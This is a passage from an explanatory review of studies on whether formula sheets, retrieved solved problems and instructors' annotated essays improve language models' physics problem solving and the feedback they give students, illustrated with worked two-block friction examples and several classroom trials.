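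The model then receives feedback that depends on the mistake. If it misread the problem, the feedback is an instruction to reread it. If it used the wrong law, the feedback includes formulas retrieved from the sheet. If it miscalculated, a program supplies the correct calculation. The model then writes a new solution, and training makes it more likely to produce solutions that stay correct for longer. After training, it solves problems without GPT-4o or the formula sheet.

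This method added about 19 points on the harder tests, roughly three times as much as formulas alone. The comparison favours it because only this method used GPT-4o to help find mistakes. Jaiswal and colleagues also trained each model only once. They did not test the three kinds of feedback separately, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the formulas in the feedback.

The absolute scores are somewhat suspect. Llama 3.2 1B scored 32.5% on JEEBench physics with plain chain-of-thought, close to the 35% that the far larger GPT-4 scored in 2023. The training problems came from preparation material for the same entrance exam. Jaiswal and colleagues found no exact copies of JEEBench questions in the training set, but they did not look systematically for reworded ones.

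Models often chose the wrong law or misapplied one even when they were given retrieved formulas. In a sample of wrong PhysicsQA answers to prompts that contained formulas, human evaluators found such mistakes in 47% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. For two of the four models, this share was higher than without formulas, but it may have risen only because calculation errors became rarer.

### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

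A supplied fact can help even if the model already knows it. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 reason about difficult science questions, extracted general facts from its reasoning, removed question-specific details, and gave the facts to smaller models. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 35.3% to 47.2% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 28.1% to 43.6%. Facts extracted from each model's own reasoning made little difference.

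These gains could mean that the small models lacked the facts or that they failed to recall them at the right moment. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a version of Qwen on mathematics and extracted facts from its reasoning about science questions. The original Qwen correctly answered 72.3% of quiz questions about the facts used for GPQA and the trained version 73.0%, so the mathematics training had added little scientific knowledge. Yet when the original model was given facts from the trained version's reasoning instead of its own, its score on another broad science test rose from 59.0% to 63.7%.

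This suggests that a good list of facts works partly by showing the model what matters in a particular question. But DeepSeek-R1 had already worked on each question before the small models saw the facts, so the selection could reveal part of the solution, which a general formula sheet would not do. The questions also covered several sciences, so the effect may be larger or smaller for physics calculations.

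### Frontier models

GPT-4-turbo solved 70% of the test problems from *Fundamentals of Physics* when given formulas, checklists and solved examples. The newer o4-mini solved nearly all the text-only problems in a later edition without any of these aids, so any further gains from formulas would have to come from harder problems.

None of these studies gave a frontier model an expert-made formula set. The closest test used a machine-made one. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 88 difficult textbook problems and 90 physics and astronomy Olympiad problems. One method, called ACE, built a playbook of formulas, strategies and common pitfalls from solved textbook exercises and added it to the model's instructions. A problem counted as solved only if every part was right.

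| What Claude Opus 4.7 received | Textbook problems | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| No added material | 59.1% | 40.0% |
| Playbook of formulas, strategies and pitfalls | 60.2% | 33.3% |
| Guidance written for each problem | not tested | 63.3% |

With the playbook, the model solved one more textbook problem and six fewer Olympiad problems. It attempted each problem only once, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The same method raised the share of textbook problems solved by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, from 17% to 31%, with eight attempts at each problem. A playbook written by experienced instructors might do better than one made by a machine, but this has not been shown for a frontier model.

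Web search gives a model access to far more than a formula sheet, but it also seems to add little. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electric power industry, found that web search improved scores by about 2% to 4% and sometimes brought in irrelevant or misleading material. This evidence is only indirect, because EPRI did not test physics formulas.

The guidance written for each Olympiad problem helped much more, with 21 more of the 90 problems solved. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote it after reading the reference solution and finding textbook passages that covered the necessary ideas. The guidance explained which concepts, formulas and examples to use and in what order, which a formula sheet leaves the solver to work out. It did not give the answer or carry out the main calculation.

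Results on the 21 extra problems probably overstate how much such guidance would help elsewhere. Chen and colleagues included an Olympiad problem only if Qwen3-8B had failed it without the guidance and then solved it with the guidance. When a different model wrote new guidance for the same problems, Qwen3-8B solved 62% of them instead of all. Even with the original guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 failed more than a third.

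## Giving the model solved problems

A formula relates quantities, and a solved problem also shows which principle the solver chose and the order of the steps. Models often get that choice or order wrong even when they can state the formula. *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (2025) cites research finding that human students benefit from detailed solutions of this kind. But some conditions in a solved problem may not hold in the next one.

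Suppose a model receives the solution to the two-block problem, in which a 10 N force pushes a 3 kg block with a 2 kg block on top. The solution first treats the blocks as one object to find the acceleration, 2 m/s², then uses the top block alone to find the friction, 4 N. If a new problem has a 20 N push, the same steps give the right answer, 8 N. If the push stays at 10 N but the coefficient of friction between the blocks is only 0.1, friction can't exceed 0.1 × 2 × 10 = 2 N (taking gravity as 10 m/s²), so the top block slips and the answer is 2 N. The first step of the solved example is no longer valid because the blocks don't move together, and a model that copies it will answer 4 N.

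### PhoPile

*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether solved problems help models in physics. Its dataset, PhoPile, comes from physics olympiads, competitions for secondary-school students, so the problems differ from ordinary college coursework. It has 390 problems from 2019 to 2021 for the models to solve, and 2,662 older problems with solutions for a search program to draw on.

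The search program scores every older problem by its similarity to the new one, and the k highest-scoring problems go into the prompt with their solutions. In the main runs, k was 2. The prompt also contained the warning "Do NOT use the conditions in the example questions".

Zheng and colleagues compared four search methods. BM25 scores how well two problems match by the words they share. The other three turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists. GPT-4 marked each answer out of ten against the reference solution, and only a ten counted as a pass. The table shows pass rates for models that received text only.

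| Model | No retrieval | BM25 | MiniLM embeddings | Dragon+ | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0% | 8.2% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 19.1% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 17.2% | 15.9% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4 | 26.4% | 25.2% | 24.1% | 25.7% | 25.2% |

Retrieval raised the pass rate in only six of the 20 combinations. GPT-4, the strongest model, did slightly worse with every search method. Its average marks fell on medium, hard and very hard problems with all four methods, and stayed level or rose slightly only on easy ones. It also did worse with three examples than with one, whichever method found them. Its best result with retrieval, 29.0%, came from a single example found by Contriever.

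Both of the large gains are doubtful evidence of better reasoning. Gemini Pro's pass rate rose by 13 points with Contriever, but its average mark fell from 5.3 to 5.2. Without retrieval, Llama 3 passed more questions than GPT-3.5 but averaged only 1.3 marks against GPT-3.5's 4.1, so most of its failed answers must have earned almost nothing. With examples from BM25, Llama 3's average rose to 4.9. The examples may mainly have shown it how to write answers the grader would credit.

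Some models also answered questions that included figures. When the search compared images as well as text, GPT-4V's pass rate rose from 21.8% to as much as 30.1%. However, 21.8% matches 17 passes out of 78 questions and 30.1% matches 31 out of 103, so the two runs probably used different sets of questions.

### Choosing between two answers

Zheng and colleagues added a step in which GPT-4 compared an answer written with retrieval to one written without it and picked the better one. This beat the no-retrieval score in 17 of the 20 combinations, but two of those results can't be right as published. DeepSeek-Math passed 4.1% of the questions without retrieval and 2.1% with MiniLM, so always picking the better answer could give at most 6.2%, but the reported figure is 17.0%. One of Llama 3's results has the same problem.

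The other 15 gains are mostly small, between two and eight extra passes out of 390 for GPT-4. They also don't show that the examples helped, because a second attempt can be right by chance where the first was wrong. In a fair comparison, GPT-4 would choose between two answers both written without retrieval.

The grading adds more uncertainty. Three instructors who train olympiad students marked the same solutions as GPT-4, and its mark equalled their average in 37% of cases. It was within one mark in 49%, within two in 73% and within three in 87%. Exact agreement is a strict test because an average of three marks often isn't a whole number. But a pass requires exactly ten, so a difference of one mark can turn a pass into a fail. Random grading errors would partly cancel out between runs with and without retrieval. They are unlikely to explain a gain as large as Llama 3's, but could easily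 explain a gain of two to eight passes. GPT-4 also did both the choosing and the grading, so it may have given higher marks to the kind of answer it had just chosen.

Fine-tuning on the older problems appears to have helped much more. Mistral 7B's score rose from 1.5% to between 21% and 25%, and Mathstral 7B's rose from 6.6% to between 27% and 29%, about level with GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues credit the fine-tuning, but all the higher scores come from runs that also used retrieved examples, so the published results do not separate the two effects.

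### How an example misleads

One PhoPile question is about an electric dipole, a pair of opposite charges a small distance apart, in an electric field. The torque on it is p₀E sin θ, where p₀ is the strength of the dipole, E the field and θ the angle between them. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 gave the right expression and scored nine. Retrieval added two problems to the prompt, one about a mass spectrometer and one about measuring the atmosphere's electric field. With these, GPT-3.5 wrote p₀E cos θ, which wrongly makes the torque greatest when the dipole lines up with the field, and scored four. All three problems involve fields and charges, but neither example uses dipole physics.

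In another question, the task is to find the launch speed of a ball that bounces off a wall at a distance L and returns to its starting point. The bounce only reverses the horizontal motion, so the ball can be treated as an ordinary projectile with a range of 2L, which gives v = √(2gL/sin 2θ). The search found two projectile problems about the ratio of height to range, neither with a wall. Following these problems, GPT-3.5 discussed maximum height and stopped before solving for the speed. Each of these questions is a single case, so chance may have played a part.

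*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured the danger more systematically with 279 hard problems from American mathematics competitions. Annotators wrote a simple variant of each problem, which the original method still solves, and a hard variant, which looks almost the same but can't be solved that way.

One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people give presentations in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six possible orders in consecutive seats meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12, even without the original problem in its prompt.

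Huang and colleagues then gave models the original problem and its solution as an example. Nearly every model improved on the simple variants. On the hard variants, large commercial models corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors, since some of the mathematics in the example still applied. But they also got wrong some problems they had solved without the example, and these new errors equaled 18% to 40%, apparently also as a share of their earlier errors. The net gain for most models was less than five points.

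A search program would not have prevented this. When Huang and colleagues used embeddings to search all 279 originals, the matching original nearly always came first for both simple and hard variants (mean reciprocal rank 0.995 and 0.986, where 1 means the match always comes first). The search finds similar wording, which is weak evidence that the original's method still applies.

### Reasoning models

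A few worked examples help newer models less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that they no longer improved strong models' mathematics and mainly set the format of the answer, though weaker models may still benefit. *LittleLearner* (2026) tested hand-written solutions on a small model (5 billion parameters) with deliberately restricted training, and found modest gains on elementary-school mathematics and none on anything more advanced.

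Solved examples can make reasoning models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to closely related problems. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy fell by 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. The comparison was with prompts containing no examples, so the length of the added text may account for part of the harm.

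Wang and colleagues blame copying from similar problems and a failure to carry over the useful strategy. In one case, the example rules out certain adjacent pairs, while the new problem rules out three occupied chairs in a row. The model ruled out any two neighbouring occupied chairs, which is too strict. Another case is less convincing because the conclusion they present as a mistake copied from the example is correct. A model arranging the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22 concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. The digits total 36, so the two sums must differ by an even number, and divisibility by 11 requires that difference to be a multiple of 11. A difference of 22 or more would leave one sum at 7 or less, but any four of these digits add up to at least 10.

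The examples helped when the model first compared the solved problem with the new one, noted which strategies carried over, and then solved the new problem with the example removed. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 on AIME 2025 from 42.0% to 48.0%, and that of GPT-4.1 from 34.0% to 48.0%. Some of the gain comes from the extra computation alone, since a vote among three attempts raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 46.7%.

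Two larger studies changed what the search retrieves. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, built collections of up to 114,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, each with a reasoning model's full working. The table shows accuracy on AIME problems from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | No retrieval | Web pages on mathematics | Working from other problems |
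|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3% | 45.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3% | 63.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 85.0% | 91.7% |

GPT-5's gain amounts to three more correct answers out of 60 problems. Gemini's gain is much larger, but better reasoning may not fully explain it. In one published case, all eight of Gemini's attempts without retrieval broke off mid-sentence. After retrieving short notes on common mistakes, it solved the problem in seven of eight attempts, although the notes came from only loosely related problems and did not contain the method.

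Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, split solutions into 32 million small questions, each with a short procedure for answering it. The procedures leave out the original problem's calculations, so the model has less to copy. A reasoning model states what it needs to work out, receives several procedures, and makes separate attempts with each. Across mathematics, science and coding tests, this improved accuracy by 19.5% on average over no retrieval. The improvement was only 8.9% over a method that made as many attempts without retrieval and chose among them similarly, so roughly half of the 19.5% gain came from the extra attempts.

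Neither study tested college physics problems that need long written solutions, and frontier models have little room to improve on many of those. Feng and colleagues have since corrected their set of PhD exam problems. GPT-6 Astra now solves 90.4% of the 602 text-only test problems without examples, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solves 88.5%, also without examples. Most of the open models they tested still solve fewer than half, so solved problems could help those models more.

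### A course's own notes and solutions

An instructor would more naturally use the course's own material than a collection of olympiad problems, and several recent tutoring systems do this. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) describes an assistant instructed to answer only from retrieved teaching materials and to encourage understanding instead of completing assessed work. *BLADE* (2026) retrieves lecture transcripts and project notebooks and gives students the lecture timestamps. These designs make answers easier to check against the course, which is useful even if the model solves no more problems.

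Search can often find the right page. In *EduMod-LLM* (2025), the best search method ranked the right material first for 78% of 111 student questions about assignments, and in the top five for 95%. But finding the right page does not guarantee a better answer. In the earlier test with passages from *University Physics*, plain retrieval made little difference.

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) found that retrieval helped more with STEM questions than with the humanities or social sciences on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The benefit depends heavily on what the model already knows. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, which compresses fuel until its nuclei fuse. Adding research literature raised Gemma 4's score from 34.7 to 48.5 with one search system and 49.4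 with another, mainly by reducing serious physics errors. GPT-5.4's score rose only from 63.2 to 63.9 and 64.5. It still had plenty of room to improve, so its remaining errors probably had causes other than missing information.

### Telling help from copying

A solved problem helps most reliably when the new problem needs the same method under the same conditions. It can help even if the two are worded differently, and similar wording doesn't guarantee that it will. An instructor building a collection of solved problems could therefore label each solution with the principle it uses and the conditions it depends on, such as "the blocks move together", and have the model check those conditions before using the solution.

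A tester cannot tell from a higher score alone whether the model reasoned better or copied. To check, the tester could write two variants of each solved problem, one with new numbers and one with a changed condition, as in the slipping-block problem. If the example helps only with new numbers, the model is probably reusing the steps without checking that they still apply. An answer of 4 N to the slipping-block problem would be direct evidence of this. If the example also helps when the condition changes, the model has learned something more general from it.

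The tester would also need a run with an unrelated solution of the same length, to separate the effect of the content from that of the format, and a run with the same number of attempts but no example. The tester must first remove near-duplicates of the test questions from the collection. Arabzadeh and colleagues removed problems that shared too many 13-word sequences with the test questions, about 1.8% of their collection, and also checked for similarity in meaning, which can catch reworded copies.

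Changed conditions are a practical concern in a course because instructors often reuse last year's question with one condition altered, and a similarity search would retrieve last year's solution.

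## Using instructors' annotations to guide feedback to students

A solved problem from last year can mislead a model if the new question has a different condition. Instructors' comments on students' work for one particular question carry much less of this risk, because new students answer the same question. Lee and colleagues built their feedback system at Purdue around such comments and tried it in spring 2026 on a single quiz question, the one about the two blocks.

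### The quiz question and its wrong answers

With a 2 kg block on top of a 3 kg block and a 10 N push to the right on the lower one, both blocks accelerate at 2 m/s², and the top block pushes back on the bottom one with 4 N to the left. The quiz was multiple choice, and each wrong option matched a common error. With these numbers, the options would be:

| Option | Answer | How a student gets it | Error |
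|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 N left | Finds the force that moves the top block, then reverses it | None |
| B | 4 N right | Finds the same force but does not reverse it | Direction |
| C | 6 N left | Reverses the force but uses 3 kg instead of 2 kg | Position |
| D | 6 N right | Uses 3 kg and does not reverse the force | Both |

The 6 N in options C and D is the total horizontal force on the bottom block, 3 × 2 = 6 N. A student who chooses either option has probably confused this total with the force from the top block alone. Students can rule out every wrong option by adding the 10 N push and the force from the top block, which must total 6 N to the right. The correct answer gives 10 − 4 = 6 N, while option B gives 14 N, C gives 4 N and D gives 16 N.

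### From old essays to new comments

Students in this course take a weekly online quiz. For one question, they write a "strategy essay" of at least 50 words explaining how they would solve it, without numbers, symbols or formulas. Lee and colleagues had essays from earlier semesters and the answer each student had chosen, so they could link a written plan to the error that followed it.

Faculty and instructors then wrote comments on 50 of these essays. The comments cover both the plan and the answer, because one student can choose the right option and another the wrong one after writing nearly the same incomplete plan.

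The 50 annotated essays went into the prompt as few-shot examples. When a student submitted a new essay, the model returned four things:

- the most likely label (correct, direction, position or both)
- its confidence in that label, from 1 to 5
- the second most likely label
- a comment of about 50 words

The comment appeared below the quiz question within a few seconds, and the student could revise and resubmit the essay. If the model predicted an error, it was prompted to point it out. If it predicted a correct answer, it could still mention common mistakes. If the two labels differed, the comment had to take both into account.

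The researchers ran the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on Purdue's computers to keep students' essays private. They told students that the model would not give solutions. The published prompt does not explicitly forbid this, and the model may have learned this restraint from the instructors' comments. If so, the comments were useful as examples of how to give feedback as well as for their physics.

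One published example also shows how selective an instructor's comment can be. A student wrote that the top block's acceleration equals its mass times the net force, divided by the total mass. That expression gives 2 × 10/5 = 4 N, which is a force and not an acceleration. The instructor's comment passes over this and only reminds the student about direction. For this question that is a sensible choice, since forgetting the direction leads to a wrong option and the slip in wording doesn't. (Lee and colleagues shortened and paraphrased the essays they published, so the slip may not be the student's.)

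### Predicting a student's error

Before the trial, Lee and colleagues tested how well a model could predict a student's answer from the essay. The few-shot version used three examples of each label, not the 50 they annotated for the quiz. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Method | One label | With a second label |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 50.0% | not tested |
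| Language model, no examples | 21.0% | 37.0% |
| Language model, three examples per label | 42.4% | 60.6% |
| Random guessing among four labels | 25% | 50%, if either label counts |

The paper does not state how the second label affects the score. If a prediction counts as right when either label matches, two different random guesses would be right half the time. The best result would then be about 11 points above chance, compared with 17 points for the same model with a single label. In that case, the second label added no real accuracy. Alternatively, considering a second label may have led the model to a better first choice, which would make the 18-point gain real.

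Without examples, the model did slightly worse than guessing. The label definitions may be partly responsible. In the prompt used for the quiz, an essay counts as a direction error if it leaves out the direction, even if the student then chooses the right answer. A model that followed this definition would often give labels that don't match the student's choice. Examples of incomplete essays by students who answered correctly could help it avoid these mismatches, which would explain some of the rise from 21.0% to 42.4%.

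The fine-tuned classifier, a small language model trained on essays from one semester, had the best single-label score. But it never identified the rarer labels, and a program that labeled every essay correct might have done almost as well, depending on how many students had answered correctly. The test sets were also small. The classifier was tested on about 110 essays, and the scores of 42.4% and 60.6% are consistent with 42 and 60 out of 99 essays. With so few essays, the difference between 42% and 50% could easily be chance, though the gain from adding examples probably isn't.

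Essays may contain too little information for accurate predictions. In an earlier Purdue study, *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (Allen, Shanker and Rebello, 2025), GPT-4o scored students' essays out of five, using a rubric and an ideal answer. On a hard question, which 47% of students got right, the essays of those who answered correctly averaged 2.14 and the others' averaged 1.12. On an easier question, which 76% got right, the averages were 2.77 and 2.53, so an essay score would have been almost useless for identifying who needed help.

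### What happened in the quiz

In the three semesters before the trial, more than half the class got the two-block question wrong. With the feedback system, fewer than 10% did. Lee and colleagues describe this as an improvement of over 80%. That figure is relative, because a rise from 50% correct to 90% is an 80% increase in the share of correct answers.

Ordinary differences between one year's students and the next can't plausibly explain such a large change. The answer probably hadn't leaked either, since the question had stayed difficult through three semesters of use. Something about the 2026 quiz almost certainly helped students answer. Identifying what helped is much harder, because Lee and colleagues did not randomly assign students to different kinds of feedback or to no feedback.

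The students being compared may also differ. The system recorded 1,042 uses, while about 1,800 students normally take the course in the spring. If the 2026 error rate covers only students who used the system, it leaves out many others, who may have been less motivated. Students received bonus credit for using the system whether or not they answered correctly, but they had also received extra credit for essays in earlier semesters, so the bonus alone is a weak explanation for the improvement.

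Writing the plan may have helped by itself. In Allen and colleagues' study, students solved the question first and explained it afterwards. If the earlier two-block quizzes worked the same way, the 2026 students, unlike earlier students, received comments and had to put their reasoning into words before choosing an answer. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of writing improves problem solving.

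The result also measures how students performed with help on the screen. Lee and colleagues used the system for only one question in one quiz and did not test whether students could later solve a similar question without it.

### Why the feedback may have worked despite weak predictions

Lee and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge. They think that because the comments are modelled on the instructors' own, they address whatever concept is likely to be missing and can help even when the predicted label is wrong. This is plausible, especially since the prompt lets the model mention common mistakes to students whose essays look correct.

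A simpler explanation fits just as well. All three errors come from two confusions, about which way the force acts and which block's mass to use, so a comment that mentions both is relevant to every student, whatever the label. A fixed sentence under the question, such as "Check which block's mass you need and which way the force acts," could do the same without a model or annotated essays.

Even a small hint can help a lot on a multiple-choice question. A student who realises that the force must oppose the push can rule out options B and D, which leaves an even chance of guessing correctly between A and C. Reconsidering the mass as well leaves only one option. On an open question, the feedback would have to correct more of the student's reasoning.

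About 78% of the students found the feedback helpful. Roughly half of the reasons they gave were that it confirmed what they already thought, and the rest were that it pointed out something they had overlooked. Allen and colleagues also found that most students rated delayed feedback as mostly useful and mostly accurate. Students who had answered incorrectly gave about the same ratings as those who had answered correctly, so the ratings are weak evidence of how much the feedback would help.

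In 209 cases in the Purdue data, about a fifth of the total, a student submitted more than one version of an essay. The model labelled 43% of the first versions correct and 72% of the last ones. However, the same model gave the advice and judged the revisions, and a student could remove a direction label just by adding the missing direction. The labels were also unstable. When a student revised an essay that the model had labelled correct, the next version received an error label 32% of the time. The model received each version without the previous ones, so it could not check whether the student had followed its earlier advice.

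The students' final answers are better evidence. Of 35 students who revised an essay that first received a direction label, 32 (91%) answered the question correctly, about the same rate as the other students. Either the conversations corrected these students' mistakes, or the label was a poor predictor of mistakes.

### Physics tutors at Harvard, in Texas and in Germany

Other physics tutors have used different kinds of expert material. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested one in a Harvard course and published their final paper in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The Hechinger Report and Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describe the preliminary results. *aiPlato* (Dange, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) examines a homework platform at the University of Texas at Arlington. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered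 Design* describes a test of a system with entrants to the German Physics Olympiad.

| Place | Material from experts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue | Definitions of three errors and 50 annotated essays, all for one question | The same question in earlier semesters |
| Harvard | Complete solutions and the instructor's feedback notes | The usual class on the same topic |
| Texas | "Expert verified knowledge", not described further | Students who attempted many optional problems and students who attempted few |
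| Germany | The concepts, assumptions, formulas and steps for each problem | None |

None of these studies included the same tutor without its expert material, so none can isolate what the material contributed.

The Harvard trial has the strongest design of the four. In the fall of 2023, researchers taught 194 students two topics, surface tension and fluid flow, a week apart. They randomly assigned students to learn one topic from the tutor at home or in the usual class, where students work on problems together and the instructor responds. The groups swapped for the other topic. Since every student learned both ways, differences in ability between the groups can't explain the result.

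Students averaged 4.4 on a short test after lessons with the tutor and 3.6 after lessons in class. The Harvard Gazette reports that the gain was about twice as large with the tutor. That implies a starting average of about 2.8, with gains of 1.6 and 0.8.

This is good evidence that a carefully prepared tutor can teach introductory material well. But students with the tutor also worked alone and at their own pace, and either could have helped. It may also have mattered that the tutor's teaching rules required it to keep its messages short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try for themselves first.

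Kestin thinks these rules were crucial, because other developers had given their tutors answer keys with less success. This suggests that correct solutions may not be enough, though the other tutors differed in other ways too. According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin was also testing the tutor as a homework assistant and saw promising signs for basic problems but not for advanced ones. The tutor's success in two introductory lessons may therefore not extend to long multi-step problems.

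In Texas, the aiPlato platform comments on a student's working line by line. In one published example, a student had to find the gravitational force at a point inside a planet, which depends on the mass closer to the centre than that point. The platform pointed out two lines in which the student had used a surface area instead of a volume.

Dange and colleagues analysed data from 87 of the 114 students in a mechanics course that offered four optional extra-credit assignments on the platform. Students who attempted more than 70% of the problems averaged 85.4% on the final exam, while those who attempted fewer than 30% averaged 71.5%. This gap of nearly 14 points is the difference between the unadjusted averages, although the paper presents it as adjusted for earlier grades. Engagement still significantly predicted exam scores after the adjustment (p = 0.012), but the paper does not report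 the size of the adjusted gap.

Even a correctly adjusted gap would not show that the feedback worked, because students who do most of the optional problems also get more practice and are probably more motivated. The high-engagement group had only 16 students. Dange and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish cause. Two of the four authors list the company behind aiPlato as an affiliation.

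The problems came mainly from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks. Without a description of the expert-verified knowledge, an instructor who wanted to copy the system would not know what to write. Some students found the feedback vague or wrong, and one complained that the chat tutor contradicted the platform's line-by-line comments.

The German Olympiad system is the clearest example of detailed expert material failing to prevent errors. In one problem, a piece of clay with mass m and speed v hits a stationary charged ball of mass M and sticks to it. Together they slide without friction towards a second, fixed ball with the same charge q, and the task is to find how close they get.

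The experts' notes divide the problem in two. Momentum conservation gives the speed after the collision:

u = mv/(m + M).

The clay and ball then slow down until all their kinetic energy has become electrical potential energy:

½(m + M)u² = q²/(4πε₀r).

Substituting u and solving for r gives

r = q²(m + M)/(2πε₀m²v²).

The notes also warn that the collision does not conserve kinetic energy. A student who missed this and gave the pair all of the clay's original kinetic energy would get a distance too small by a factor of m/(m + M), or half the correct distance if the clay and ball had equal masses.

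GPT-4o received these notes, the student's solution and an instruction not to reveal the full answer unless the student had nearly reached it. The researchers checked the feedback in 64 cases and found errors in 13 (20%). Some were miscalculations, while others were more serious, such as wrong physical assumptions. In two cases, GPT-4o rejected a correct solution because the student had placed the axes in an unusual way. The researchers acknowledge that notes built around one standard solution can encourage this kind of mistake.

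Students rarely noticed the errors. On the most popular problem, they rated the feedback's correctness at 4.3 out of 5 when it was correct and 4.0 when it contained an error, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o is much older than the models available now, so the 20% may overstate current error rates. The researchers expected the notes to reduce errors, but they didn't test a version without the notes, so we can't tell whether they did.

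### The nearest tests of expert material

A randomised trial in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school comes closest to the comparison missing at Purdue. In the fall of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes, with nearly 1,000 students in total, to one of three conditions (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*).

One group practised with their books and notes. Another used GPT-4 with a prompt that contained the problem and an instruction to act as a tutor, which is close to a persona prompt. The third used GPT-4 with a prompt that also included teachers' solutions, common student mistakes, advice on feedback, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without any help. The table's figures for the two GPT-4 groups are the estimated effects added to the averages for the group without AI.

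| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 told to act as a tutor | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 with teachers' material and a hints-only rule | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students who used the fuller prompt scored higher than those who used the simple one, by 22 points in practice and five in the exam. But they did no better in the exam than students who had no AI, even though they believed they had. This is another reason not to treat favourable student surveys as evidence of learning.

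The trial can't fully separate the effect of the teachers' material from that of the hints-only rule, but some of its results help distinguish them. When Bastani and colleagues asked the simple version for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. On problems it always solved correctly, they estimate that students' practice scores rose by about 36 points with the simple version and 34 with the fuller one. The teachers' solutions therefore seem to have improved practice scores mainly by replacing GPT-4's wrong answers. They would help less with a current model that already solves the problems.

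GPT-4's wrong answers explained little of the drop in exam scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had mostly used the simple version as a crutch, which probably lowered their scores. If so, the rule against giving answers probably protected students more than the teachers' solutions did. An instructor could add that rule to a prompt without writing any annotations.

The Purdue system also withheld answers, so it is less likely to have done the same harm. But students can improve a lot during a quiz without benefiting later, as the practice scores from Turkey show.

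Another randomised experiment, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), assigned 274 participants to ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints or no hints on algebra and statistics problems. Only ChatGPT's hints led to significantly larger learning gains than no hints, but the difference between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' hints was not significant.

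With about 90 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, so "equivalent" is too strong a word for the result. The problems were also more routine than a long physics derivation. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that help must come from an expert to be effective, at least in mathematics of this kind.

### The comparison Purdue did not make

Lee and colleagues' trial therefore did not test their claim that expert annotations bring significant benefits over persona-based prompts. In a survey the semester before, they compared two styles of feedback. GPT-5.1 wrote one comment for novices and another for advanced students, both from a single prompt that included an expert's essay. Stronger and weaker students alike preferred the novice version. This result is evidence about tone and complexity, but not about whether the essay was useful, because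 the prompt for both comments included it.

The results of the prediction test are more relevant, since examples doubled the model's accuracy at predicting errors compared with no examples. But the test did not compare instructors' annotations with a persona or measure the quality of the feedback.

A course of this size could run the missing comparison in a single quiz. The researchers would have every student write an essay before answering, then randomly assign each student to one of four conditions:

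- a fixed reminder to check the direction and the mass
- feedback from a model with only a persona and an instruction not to reveal the answer
- the same feedback prompt with definitions of the three errors added
- the same prompt with the definitions and the instructors' annotated essays

Comparing the last two conditions would isolate the effect of the annotated essays, and comparing either with the fixed reminder would show whether students needed a model at all. With 1,042 students, each group would have about 260, which would more often than not be enough to detect a difference between, say, 85% and 93% correct. A harder question would make a better test, because if nearly everyone succeeds with the simplest reminder, a better method has no room to show an advantage.

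The students would also need to answer a later question without help, and memorising the first answer should not be enough to get it right. Suppose the 10 N force pushes the top block to the right instead of the bottom one, and the blocks still move together. The acceleration is again 2 m/s², but the top block now moves the bottom one, which requires a force of 3 × 2 = 6 N to the right. In the original question, that was option D, the answer with both errors. A student who had learned only to use the top block's mass and reverse the direction would wrongly answer 4 N to the left.
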